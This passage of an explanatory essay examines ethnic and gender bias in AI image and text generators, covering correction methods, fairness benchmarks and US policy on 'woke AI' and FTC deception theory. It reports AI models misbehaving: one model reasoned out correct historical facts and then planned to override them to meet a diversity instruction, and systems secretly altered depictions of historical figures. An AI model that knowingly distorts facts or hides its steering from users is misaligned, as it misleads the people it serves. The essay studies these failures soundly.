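where r is the average reward for stories about that group and β sets how strongly the model keeps its old habits. Suppose a model makes 80% of its senators white and 20% non-white. If judges favour the second kind by 1.39β, the result is an even split. If they favour it by twice as much, the result is 20% white and 80% non-white.

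A mild preference can therefore overturn a pattern completely. This might help explain why the models Zheng and colleagues tested made most of their American chief executives women, though the researchers didn't trace the cause. Developers can reduce the problem by having judges rate whole sets of stories instead of single ones.

Another method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. A developer runs the model on pairs of texts that differ only in a character's ethnicity, and averages the differences in activations to get a direction v. During writing, the software replaces the activations h with

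h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A fixed push moves every story the same way, so the software would have to vary it at random, as Fair Diffusion does. The developer could instead remove the direction altogether, but then the model might lose information that it needs. A biography of Blanche Bruce makes little sense if the model can't represent that he was Black.

Changing a character's stated ethnicity may also leave the rest of the story unchanged. The model could still give its Latino senators the subordinate roles it used to give characters called Maria. There is little public evidence on how well any of these methods work for ethnicity in stories about leaders.

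### How a change spreads to other requests

A developer who changes how a model draws "a senator" usually wants its images of "a senator in 1850" to stay the same. This is hard because the two prompts share a word and have similar embeddings.

Concept editing shows why. Suppose a developer makes the smallest change to the weights that shifts the signal for a request with embedding c by an amount u, and protects nothing else. The signal for another request, with embedding c′, then shifts by

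u × (c · c′) / (c · c)

The fraction measures how much the two embeddings overlap. If it were 0.7, for example, "a senator in 1850" would get 70% of the change meant for "a senator". Fine-tuning has no such simple formula, but its effects can also spread between prompts whose embeddings overlap.

The protected list reduces the problem. When Gandikota and colleagues added one to an older editing method, the average deviation from an even gender split fell from 0.44 to 0.31. Edits to one job had apparently been affecting others. A developer could protect "the Founding Fathers" in the same way, but nobody can list every historical subject, and protecting a phrase that closely resembles the edited one weakens the edit.

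Shen and colleagues looked for side effects in six pictures for each of 19 prompts from real users. Their corrected model still drew most celebrities well but seemed worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg. They had not trained the correction on requests for a painting of a woman, but it still added Asian women to those pictures, though not Black or Indian women. These findings are mostly one researcher's impressions of a few pictures.

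Fu and colleagues tested historical requests more directly, using the prompts "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Their method, FairImagen, kept the people mostly male, while prompts that named each gender in turn added some women. The researchers attribute this to the strong gender association of such requests, which FairImagen doesn't override. The result is encouraging, but they measured only gender. The strength of an association is also an unreliable guide to historical fact, because a model may associate "chief executive" with white men about as strongly as it does "the King of France".

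*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) includes a useful count of how often a model draws the wrong gender when the request specifies "a man" or "a woman", across 83 occupations. The same test could be run for ethnicity by asking a corrected model for "a Korean American senator" and counting how often it gets the ethnicity wrong.

Some evidence suggests that variety and accuracy can improve together. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's pictures were more varied than DALL·E 3's for open requests and more often matched expectations for subjects such as the Founding Fathers. But the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of a correction. A more direct test would compare the ethnicities in one model's pictures of "the Senate in 1850" before and after a developer corrects how it depicts "a senator".

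## Telling historical requests from open ones

Most people on either side of the dispute could accept a system that showed the Senate of 1850 as all white but varied the ethnicity of the people it drew for "a senator". Such a system has to distinguish historical requests from open ones and, for historical ones, determine who was there and draw those people. Researchers have tested all of these abilities, though seldom together.

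### Accuracy about past events

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues test how accurately image models show who took part in past events. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs an event since 1700 with a role in it, such as the local population at the founding of the People's Republic of China.

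The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and roles, wrote search queries, read the Wikipedia passages they returned and recorded which of seven racial groups took part. The team kept a group on the list only if GPT-4o could cite supporting text. Two volunteers then checked 100 of the race cases and judged 93% of the lists correct. But a group that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as absent, so the labels can be wrong where the historical record is incomplete.

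The researchers asked each model for "the faces of the representative people" in the role, and the classifier FairFace assigned a race to every face. The main score for a picture is

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

If only white people took part and the picture shows white, Black and Latino faces, the model correctly includes one of the seven groups and correctly leaves out four, so it scores 5/7, or 71%.

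With a plain prompt, DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9%. OpenAI's own prompt rewriting may have lowered that figure, but Stable Diffusion 2, which doesn't rewrite prompts, scored 63.7%. So both models were often wrong even when the prompt didn't ask for diversity. DALL·E 3's images from plain prompts showed an average of 1.3 more groups than the labels did.

Two diversity instructions made this worse. Adding "from diverse racial groups" lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy to 56.6%, and a longer instruction saying that anyone could hold the role "irrespective of their skin color or races" lowered it to 56.4%. The number of extra groups rose to about two per picture. But across the two instructions, pictures became more varied in 55% of the race cases, and in about a third of those cases accuracy did not fall. In some of them, the picture made without the instruction may have left out people who were really there.

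The scores probably make the models look less accurate than they were. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checked FairFace on 100 generated pictures and found that it got race wrong 19.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, FairFace would label at least one man as non-white in about two thirds of correct pictures of five white men.

The score also favors pictures that show few groups, because most groups are absent from most events. White people took part in 383 of the 600 race cases, Black people in 223 and every other group in fewer. From these counts, a program that drew only white people for every event, even the Haitian Revolution, would score about 72%, which is higher than DALL·E 3 scored with any prompt. A rise of a few points may therefore mean that a model drew fewer groups, without getting much better at choosing the right ones.

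### Adding facts to the request

Wan and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Their method, fact-augmented intervention, adds a step before the picture:

1. The system receives a historical request that includes a diversity instruction.
2. A language model sets out who took part in the event, either from memory or by summarising passages retrieved from Wikipedia.
3. The system adds these facts to the prompt.
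4. The image model draws the picture from the longer prompt.

They compared this with telling the language model to "think step by step". DALL·E 3's accuracy on the racial groups involved was 64.9% with a plain prompt.

| Added to the diversity instruction | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of their skin color or races" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
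| Facts from the language model's memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Retrieved facts gave the best results with both instructions and raised accuracy above that of the plain prompt. Facts from memory were less reliable. With reasoning alone, the language model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event, then plan how to change that because it had been instructed to produce diverse results. Correct facts are not enough unless the system's instructions rank them above variety.

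The result for retrieval somewhat overstates how well the method works. The method searches Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that produced the benchmark's labels, so if Wikipedia leaves a group out, the method's output and the labels will contain the same error. All the requests were also historical, so the experiment can't show whether the method would leave an open request like "a senator" unchanged or match it to the makeup of the real Senate.

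OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3, and Stable Diffusion 2 is older still, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. Combining a general instruction with particular facts is still a problem.

### OpenAI's own test

In March 2025, OpenAI published a much more favourable result. It tested whether its models changed the expected attributes of well-specified groups, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". DALL·E 3's pictures matched expectations 92% of the time and GPT-4o's 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning that good models now score too high for it to distinguish them from better ones.

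DALL·E 3's 92% in OpenAI's test is hard to compare with its 65% on DoFaiR. OpenAI chose subjects for which everyone shown should share the relevant trait, and at least one of its examples is extremely famous. DoFaiR includes many lesser-known events, and its cases involve more than two racial groups on average. OpenAI also didn't publish its full list of prompts or say how many there were.

A test limited to uniform groups misses requests for pictures of a few members of a nearly uniform group. About 75 people sat in the Senate in early 1876, and one of them, Blanche Bruce, was Black. A picture of eight senators chosen at random should include Bruce only about 11% of the time. DoFaiR's scoring would penalize the other 89% of pictures for leaving out a group that took part. It would be fairer to measure whether he appears about as often as he should across many pictures, or to apply the stricter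 standard only to pictures of the whole chamber.

OpenAI's test covers only requests that don't state an ethnicity. If a user asks for a Black founding father, the company expects the model to draw one, "even if that means being historically inaccurate".

### Whether accuracy limits variety

Huang and colleagues, whose paper later appeared as *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, proved that accuracy and variety can conflict. The proof is short. Suppose a question has k possible groups as answers, one of which is correct, and a model gives the correct one a share *a* of the time. The wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − a. Entropy, the measure of variety used in many audits, is highest when the model spreads those wrong answers evenly, so that each of the other k − 1 groups gets (1 − a)/(k − 1). The highest possible normalised entropy is therefore

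H_max = −[(1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a] / log k

With four groups, the limit works out as follows.

| Accuracy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 25% (chance) | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 |

The limit applies only when the same requests count towards both scores, so it doesn't prove that developers must choose between truth and diversity. A model that is right 90% of the time about the Senate of 1850 can't also show much variety there, nor should it. But the formula doesn't limit the variety of its answers to "a senator", because that request has no correct answer.

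Suppose a system recognises 90% of historical requests and draws them all correctly. It mistakes the other 10% for open requests and picks evenly among four groups, so it gets a quarter of them right by chance. Its accuracy on historical requests is therefore 92.5%. It can still reach the maximum entropy of 1 on open requests, although the formula would cap entropy at 0.25 if accuracy and entropy were measured on the same requests. The system is limited by how well it tells the two kinds of request apart.

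Some audits avoid the conflict by measuring variety only for prompts that have no single correct answer. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "a photo of a person" and versions that add a word such as "successful" or "professional". They found that a model's pictures can look balanced with the plain prompt but become skewed when such a word is added. This matters for pictures of leaders because "a successful person" is close to what many people mean by a chief executive.

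Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of request. They asked which group ranked highest or lowest on 19 statistics about the United States, such as voter turnout and weekly income. They then wrote scenarios in which group averages shouldn't decide the answer, such as a teacher judging which of four pupils will probably qualify for university. The table shows the results for race.

| Model | Accuracy on factual requests | Entropy on factual requests | Entropy on scenarios |
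|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (text) | 55% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| DALL·E 3 | 30% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Midjourney | 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 24% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 23% | 0.46 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o treated the two kinds of request very differently. The image models hardly distinguished them, and their accuracy was close to the 25% expected by chance. That isn't surprising, since the factual prompts were for things like a portrait of a person "representing" the highest rate of something, which few people would request.

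GPT-4o's success is also weaker evidence than it seems of how it would handle open requests for leaders. Each scenario offered it four people with randomly assigned races, so a model that always picked the first person on the list would have scored close to 1. A model writing a story about a senator has no list to choose from. The combined fairness score is also a poor measure for this purpose because it gives full marks to a model that draws the same group for every request, even one that only ever draws white people.

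### Recognising the kind of request

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested recognition more directly with pictures. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 short prompts. Twenty leave the person's attributes open, such as "CEO" and "aristocrat". Another 20 have a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 have a fixed race, such as "samurai". The researchers scored models on two measures:

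precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that could correctly appear

The benchmark counts all four of its racial groups as correct for chief executives, so a model that depicts only one group scores 1 on precision but a quarter on recall. It counts only one group as correct for samurai, so a model that depicts all four scores 1 on recall but a quarter on precision.

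Nearly all the models had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely added a group the benchmark ruled out but showed too little variety in response to open requests. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the best recall but more unwanted changes to fixed requests. By this evidence, too little variety was a more common failure in 2025 than the unwanted variety that made Gemini notorious.

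The team then used a language model, Llama 3, to check each request before Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the image. Llama 3 completed a sentence about the gender and descent of the person's face several times, and the team used the majority answer to choose what to vary. Adding the chosen attributes to the prompt gave better precision and recall than Stable Diffusion alone. Varying people at random, without this check, produced more errors on requests where those attributes were fixed.

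This is good evidence that a language model can sort simple requests, although 60 prompts are too few to cover the difficult ones. Some of the benchmark's answers are also questionable. It lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, which can't be right. It also lists "Roman legionary", although Rome recruited soldiers around the Mediterranean, including in North Africa and Syria. A model that matched the benchmark on every prompt would repeat these mistakes.

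Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers have trained and tested language models to ignore differences that matter. On 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, a model could get a perfect score by treating all groups alike. In one of their examples of the result, Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

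Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between groups. One asks which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020, for example. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. They report two scores:

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

N is the number of questions that call for a distinction, and A is how many of those the model gets right. F is the number of times the model draws a distinction where it shouldn't. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 such questions right and draws 200 unwarranted distinctions elsewhere, it scores 0.60 and 0.75.

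GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Among ten models, the more capable ones did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

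A blanket instruction mostly replaces one kind of error with the other, which fits what happened when Google applied a push for diversity to historical requests. The evidence is indirect because the questions cover religion, law and disability as well as race, and none is a request for a story. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out creative requests because it is unclear whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They suggest offering several options for such requests. Google Translate, for example, gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the ambiguous Turkish sentence "o bir doktor".

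Developers worried mainly about headlines will also tend to treat doubtful requests as historical, because the opposite error is easier to notice. A single picture can embarrass the company within hours if the system treats the Founding Fathers as an open request, but a white man looks normal even when the system has wrongly treated "a senator" as a historical request.

### Searching before drawing

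Newer systems can search for facts before they generate an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about the request, searches the web and can make several pictures from one prompt. This resembles a built-in version of fact-augmented intervention. Planning several pictures together could also help with open requests, because the system can vary the people across the set instead of generating each one separately.

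OpenAI hasn't published figures to confirm the natural expectation that such a system would be much more accurate. The card reports how often the system blocks pictures that break its rules, but gives no results for historical accuracy or for the ethnicity of the people shown. OpenAI's September 2026 card for the 2.5 version doesn't give these results either.

Researchers have begun to test search more generally. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) scores pictures on whether they correctly show details that a grader can check against outside sources, with a reference picture for comparison. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) has prompts from 22 domains, each with a checklist of what the picture should contain. It argues that image models fail on such requests because they lack knowledge of the world, even when they draw well. It covers historical artefacts, among other things, and a checklist for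 "the Senate in 1876" could easily include the ethnicity of the members.

Search should help most with named people and documented events. A system that finds a biography of Ezekiel Gillespie should be able to avoid drawing him as a white man, if the image model follows the prompt. But search can't show whether someone who types "a senator" wants an image that reflects today's Senate or a character for a novel. It could even make the images for open requests less varied, if the system finds photographs of real senators and copies whoever appears most often.

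### Hard cases

Some requests are partly historical and partly open. "A medieval king" gives a period but no place. Mansa Musa ruled Mali in the 14th century, and Ethiopia and the Khmer Empire also had kings during the Middle Ages. But in everyday English "medieval" usually suggests Europe, so many users will expect a European king. DivBench avoids this ambiguity by specifying a "medieval European peasant".

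As with a plain "king", the system can vary the place and let the ethnicity follow from it. The share of kings from group *a* is then

p(a) = Σ s(c) · f(a | c, t)

where s(c) is how often the system chooses place c, and f(a | c, t) is group *a*'s share of the kings who ruled there in period t. If the system set 70% of its pictures in Europe, 15% in Mali or Ethiopia and 15% in Asia (invented weights), about 15% of the kings would be Black. If the user asks for "a medieval British king", the place is fixed and the variety in ethnicity disappears.

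The weights are still a choice, and if the developer doesn't set them, the training data will determine them. *Synthetic History* used 1,000 prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century", which also give a time without a place. Three image models generally drew more white people than GPT-4o estimated to be plausible, and the gap shrank for the 21st century. GPT-4o's estimates are rough, but the pattern is what one would expect if an old date alone makes the models more likely to depict Europe.

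"A 1920s executive" is harder in a different way, because the historical pattern is strong but has exceptions. In the United States, nearly every executive of a large company was white. But C. C. Spaulding became president of North Carolina Mutual, a Black-owned insurance company, in 1923, and Maggie Lena Walker ran a bank in Richmond, Virginia, for most of the decade. A picture of a Black executive in the 1920s is therefore historically possible but not typical, and it would be most convincing in a setting like theirs.

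An even split would badly misrepresent the period, while a rule that allowed only white executives would leave out Spaulding and Walker. Matching the historical proportions avoids both errors across many images, but any one user would hardly notice. If 2% of executives were Black (an invented figure), about 92% of batches of four pictures would show only white people. In a history lesson, that is a reason to ask for Spaulding by name so that the exceptions are shown. For a 1920s-themed party invitation, accuracy about boardrooms hardly matters, and a varied set would do no harm.

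The date can also change how easily viewers see ethnicity. In *Synthetic History*, between 73% and 82% of the pictures set in the 1910s and 1930s were black and white, depending on the model and decade. Skin tone is harder to judge in these pictures, both for users and for the classifiers auditors use.

Historical fiction combines a real setting with invented people. If a user asks only for "a story set in the Senate in 1850," the senators should be white men, because a Black senator would turn the story into alternate history, which the user didn't request. But the main character need not be a senator. Washington had thousands of free Black residents that year, as well as enslaved people, and the story could follow a messenger or a visitor in the gallery. A model can vary the characters a good deal without changing who held power.

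Whether a request calls for historical accuracy depends partly on genre. Readers of a realistic novel about 1850 expect the author to respect the record, but the audience of *Hamilton* does not. Casting also differs from depiction. A Black founding father in a textbook is a factual error, but Gemini's casting suggestion for the last emperor of China is not. The objection to that suggestion is a judgement about who should get to play whom, and the same judgement could favour *Hamilton*'s casting and oppose Cumberbatch's. If the user mentions a musical or an alternate history, the model has good reason to depart from the record. Without such a clue, following the record for office-holders is the safer default, since a user who wants something else can ask for it in a few words.

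## Who decides, and what users are told

So far, the companies that make the models have set the default, and users have been free to ask for something else. Since July 2025, the United States government has also tried to influence the default, first as a buyer of AI and then through consumer-protection law.

### The company's default

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it said that the default mix of people in the model's pictures need not match the make-up of any particular region, and that the model should follow any preference the user states. The company wants to eventually suit the defaults to the user's location.

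This was at least OpenAI's third approach in three years. In 2022 it used world-population weights, which users learned about from a spokesperson, and in 2023 it switched to equal probabilities, which they learned about from ChatGPT.

In 2025 OpenAI published how often its models drew people from each group, so outsiders could judge the default. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, and Images 2.5, in September, contain no demographic results. After the problems with Gemini, Google promised to keep showing a range of people when a request doesn't specify whom to show, but it gave no target for how varied they should be.

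Localised defaults seem sensible for "a chief executive" typed in Lagos, but they work less well when the request names a place. Someone in Tokyo who asks for a United States senator doesn't want a Japanese one. Location also reveals little about the user. Maine is about nine-tenths white, so localised defaults would show a Black user there fewer Black faces than one in Georgia. And in a country where one group has long held nearly all the top jobs, a default matched to local boardrooms would preserve that pattern in the images shown to people it excluded.

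Some models already localise by accident. In Klassert and colleagues' audit, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated far more white faces for German prompts than for English ones, though presumably nobody chose that mix as right for Germany.

Leaving the default to companies has practical advantages, since they know their own systems and can repair a fault within days. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that competition pushes them to correct mistakes, citing Google, which revised its chatbot quickly after public criticism. But companies face that pressure much sooner over an obvious error, such as a picture of a Black Founding Father, than over a skew in open requests, because a customer would need dozens of pictures from each company to compare their defaults.

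### What users can change

If companies always followed stated preferences, it might seem that the default hardly mattered. That depends on how many people state one. Across all the pictures of senators that a service produces, the white share is

w = d · w_d + (1 − d) · w_u

where d is the share of pictures for which users keep the default, w_d is the white share under the default, and w_u is the white share when users choose for themselves. Suppose users keep the default for nine pictures in ten and otherwise ask for a white senator 80% of the time (both numbers are invented). A default matched to the US population, which is 58% white, gives an overall white share of 60%. A default matched to the Senate, which is 84% white, gives 84%. Users have exactly the same freedom in both cases.

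Research on other choices suggests that d is high. In a 2001 study of retirement saving, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that many more employees joined a company's plan once it enrolled new staff automatically, and that many kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked. Changing a portrait takes less effort than changing a pension, but people usually care less about the face on a slide than about their savings.

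A chatbot could avoid relying on a default by asking whom the user has in mind. Asking every time would be tiresome and would make people answer a question about race even for a simple request like a birthday card. Their answers may also reproduce the historical pattern. Most of Petsko and Rosette's participants, for example, assumed that an interviewee was white even when told that most of the company wasn't. People who value the user's choice above all can accept that result, but it probably won't satisfy those who worry about carrying old exclusion forward.

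A better question might be "Should this look like the real Senate?" because it is about the picture's purpose, which determines the right reference. The question is needed only when that purpose is unclear.

Visible rewriting requires even less of the user. The service shows the request it sent to the model, such as "a portrait of a Latino senator", and marks the added word so that the user can delete it. This would address much of the complaint about hidden changes, but it only works for prompt rewriting. If a company changes the ethnic mix of its output by fine-tuning the model, there is no added word to show.

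### Federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It opens with a complaint that an AI model changed the race or sex of the American founders, Vikings and the Pope when asked for pictures of them. The model is plainly Gemini, though the order doesn't name it.

Only the founders in that list are particular people of known ethnicity, so the example combines a clear error about race with two more debatable cases.

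The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** When a user wants facts or analysis, the model must be truthful and put historical accuracy first. It must also acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

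The first principle fits historical requests well, but it hardly applies to a request for "a senator", because someone who wants a character for a story isn't seeking facts. The second could apply, since the order includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in the ideology it opposes. A hidden instruction to vary senators' descent seems to be an example of such manipulation. The order doesn't specify whether matching the census, or tuning a model to match the historical Senate, would also be manipulation.

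It applies only to what the government buys, and it advises the government to hesitate before regulating how models work in the private market. It also covers only language models, though later guidance is to set out when agencies should consider applying the principles to other kinds. That limit is odd because the opening example is about pictures. However, Gemini's language model probably rewrote the picture requests, and GPT-4o draws pictures itself, so language models and image generators are hard to separate in practice.

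Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications or evaluations. The order tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance also relies largely on documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. A vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

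A company may not want to maintain one model for agencies and another for everyone else, so the order could affect ordinary users indirectly.

### The FTC's deception theory

Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, aimed mainly to stop states from regulating AI separately. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

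The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted two to none to request comments. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC doesn't seem to have issued a final version since.

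The law firm summary in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the theory in enough detail to set out its steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as faithfully and accurately as they can.
2. Consumers reasonably expect this.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward some other objective, without telling users, defeats that expectation.
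4. If this is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, it is deceptive and breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act.

The FTC gives an example close to this dispute, in which a company secretly trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question in order to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices". Errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, don't count as steering, but a company could still face consequences for misleading people about how often they happen.

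Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the FTC's legal theory is narrower than its rhetoric, because it covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models produce. A company could openly sell a chatbot with a political slant. But the FTC also treats ordinary marketing as an implied promise of neutrality, so a company that says nothing about a slant may already have deceived its customers. Moriarty, who once advised the FTC's chair, recalls that the commission rejected a similarly broad theory in a case about the manufacturer International Harvester, because treating silence alone as deception would have had almost no limit.

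According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft also lists changes made under political or public pressure as a possible concern. Google changed Gemini under such pressure in 2024, and ICLE cites that episode as an example of the market working properly.

The part about state law matters less for generated pictures because the FTC's main target is Colorado's AI law, which concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a state consumer-protection law can't be deceptive, and that only Congress can override such laws. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, identifies a problem in the FTC's own reasoning. If adequate disclosure prevents deception, a company can comply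 with both state and federal law by obeying the state and telling its users.

### Free speech and the power to define accuracy

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group, wants the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group argues that reasonable consumers wouldn't expect a product advertised as useful and reliable to favour liberal positions.

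Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the online civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the draft. Their joint comments compare it to a rule declaring that newspapers implicitly promise the truth and requiring any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people, they argue, would call that consumer protection. The groups regard a developer's choices about training and instructions as editorial judgements, which the First Amendment protects.

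Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, agree with the FTC that state AI laws threaten free speech, but they don't want a federal agency to decide what is true instead. They observe that the FTC's earlier cases involved things it could check, such as hidden fees or a product that supposedly prevented disease, while a slogan like "truth-seeking AI companion" is much vaguer. ICLE, which also favours national rules over a patchwork of state ones, wants the FTC to revise the statement substantially and limit itself to concrete false claims that affect what people buy.

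Cato's objection is much weaker for historical requests than for open ones. If a company advertises a model as accurate but secretly instructs it to diversify the people in all its images, anyone can compare its picture of the Constitutional Convention with the list of delegates, but there is no such list for a portrait of an invented senator.

Both Cato and EFF's group warn that later commissioners could use the same power for opposite ends. For example, a future FTC could decide that Americans expect "a senator" to reflect the whole public, and that a company whose model draws almost only white senators is deceiving them. There is already some reason to worry about selective use. CyberScoop reports that the draft's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, but that the draft omits Elon Musk's publicly admitted interventions in the answers of Grok, his company's model.

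### Whether "accuracy" covers an open request

Unlike the FTC's example, a request for "a portrait of a senator" doesn't involve a factual question. Only the mix of people across many pictures can be wrong, and the request doesn't specify what that mix should be.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that accuracy makes sense for individual facts in a language model's output but is incoherent as a measure of the model's overall behaviour, just as it would be for a search engine's algorithm. In the strictest technical sense, they add, a language model is accurate when it matches the probabilities of the text it learned from. By that standard, an accurate model asked for a senator would produce whichever kind the records make likely, preserving the historical skew. But a model trained only to match that text can barely hold a conversation. Developers have to train it further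 to make it useful, and in doing so they unavoidably choose which answers to prefer.

The FTC has a fallback argument, because its theory is about users' expectations. A user who types "a senator" and gets "a Latino senator" has received something the company added for its own reasons. Whether this misleads anyone depends on what people expect, and the draft cites no survey on that. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the draft does assert that consumers accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. That is worrying when the question is about the Senate of 1850, but an invented senator has no facts to check.

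The table applies the theory to five cases. The last column is a reading of the draft, since no court has tested it.

| Case | Deliberate, hidden steering? | What the user probably expects | Deceptive under the FTC's theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction adds Asian and Black men to "the Founding Fathers" | Yes | The men who were there | Probably |
| A hidden instruction varies the ethnicity of "a senator" | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful |
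| A developer secretly tunes "a senator" to match past office-holders | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful |
| A model nobody adjusted for ethnicity draws nearly all senators white | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| A model draws Ezekiel Gillespie as white after the user asks for a Black man | Apparently not | A Black man | Probably not |

The last row is the clearest inaccuracy in the table, but under the theory it would probably be excused as a limit of the technology. The third and fourth cases could produce identical pictures, but only the third would carry legal risk. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by never examining its default, which is a poor incentive if the aim is accuracy.

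The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The objection is right for cases like Gillespie's, where the same correction would make the picture both fairer and more accurate. For an open request, though, reducing the skew doesn't change the picture's accuracy.

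Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, came close to a workable division in their letter to the FTC. They wrote that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but must also prevent stereotypes and unequal treatment, and they asked how the FTC would keep such efforts lawful. A final policy could address this by applying only to requests for facts.

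### Whether disclosure would satisfy each side

The executive order on purchasing and the FTC's draft both include disclosure, and many of the critics want some form of it. They disagree about what a company should have to disclose.

The FTC would accept a disclosure that changes what users expect. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the notice has to be more prominent the further the product departs from those expectations. ICLE objects that companies already warn of errors, and cites OpenAI's statement that "accuracy will never reach 100%". The think tank R Street also doubts that the FTC could prove deception when most models carry such notices. But users who read a warning about mistakes still don't learn that the company has deliberately chosen an ethnic mix, so the warning doesn't address the FTC's complaint.

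Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to requiring a company to announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, because this would force it to profess a belief. They are more open to requiring companies to publish facts, such as a model's training sources or its existing system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

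The wording could make a real difference. The three groups oppose confessions like "We have put equity ahead of accuracy." A factual statement like "When you don't state an ethnicity, we choose one using US census shares" tells users more, and they could act on it. The FTC could accept that statement if it appeared beside the picture. Cato would still prefer public education to a legal requirement, but its argument gives a company no reason to avoid publishing such a sentence voluntarily.

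Disclosure should largely satisfy people who object to Gemini's hidden changes out of respect for the user, as long as the notice comes with a way to change the setting. People who care most about accuracy have less reason to be satisfied, because the person who makes a picture sees the notice but a pupil who finds the picture on a classroom slide doesn't. The federal purchasing order also offers disclosure as a way to meet its neutrality principle but not its truth-seeking principle, so a vendor couldn't use it to excuse false pictures of the founders where the truth-seeking principle applies. Advocates of correction can accept disclosure of a varied default. They should also want disclosure of a skewed one, because without a notice, a user who sees only white senators has no reason to think that anyone chose that result.

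Publishing the system prompt would have exposed the 2023 instruction to choose descents with equal probability, but it would not show a mix that a company had set through fine-tuning or a skew left over from the training data. To find those, users and regulators need counts of the people the model draws when someone asks for "a senator" and for "the Senate in 1850".
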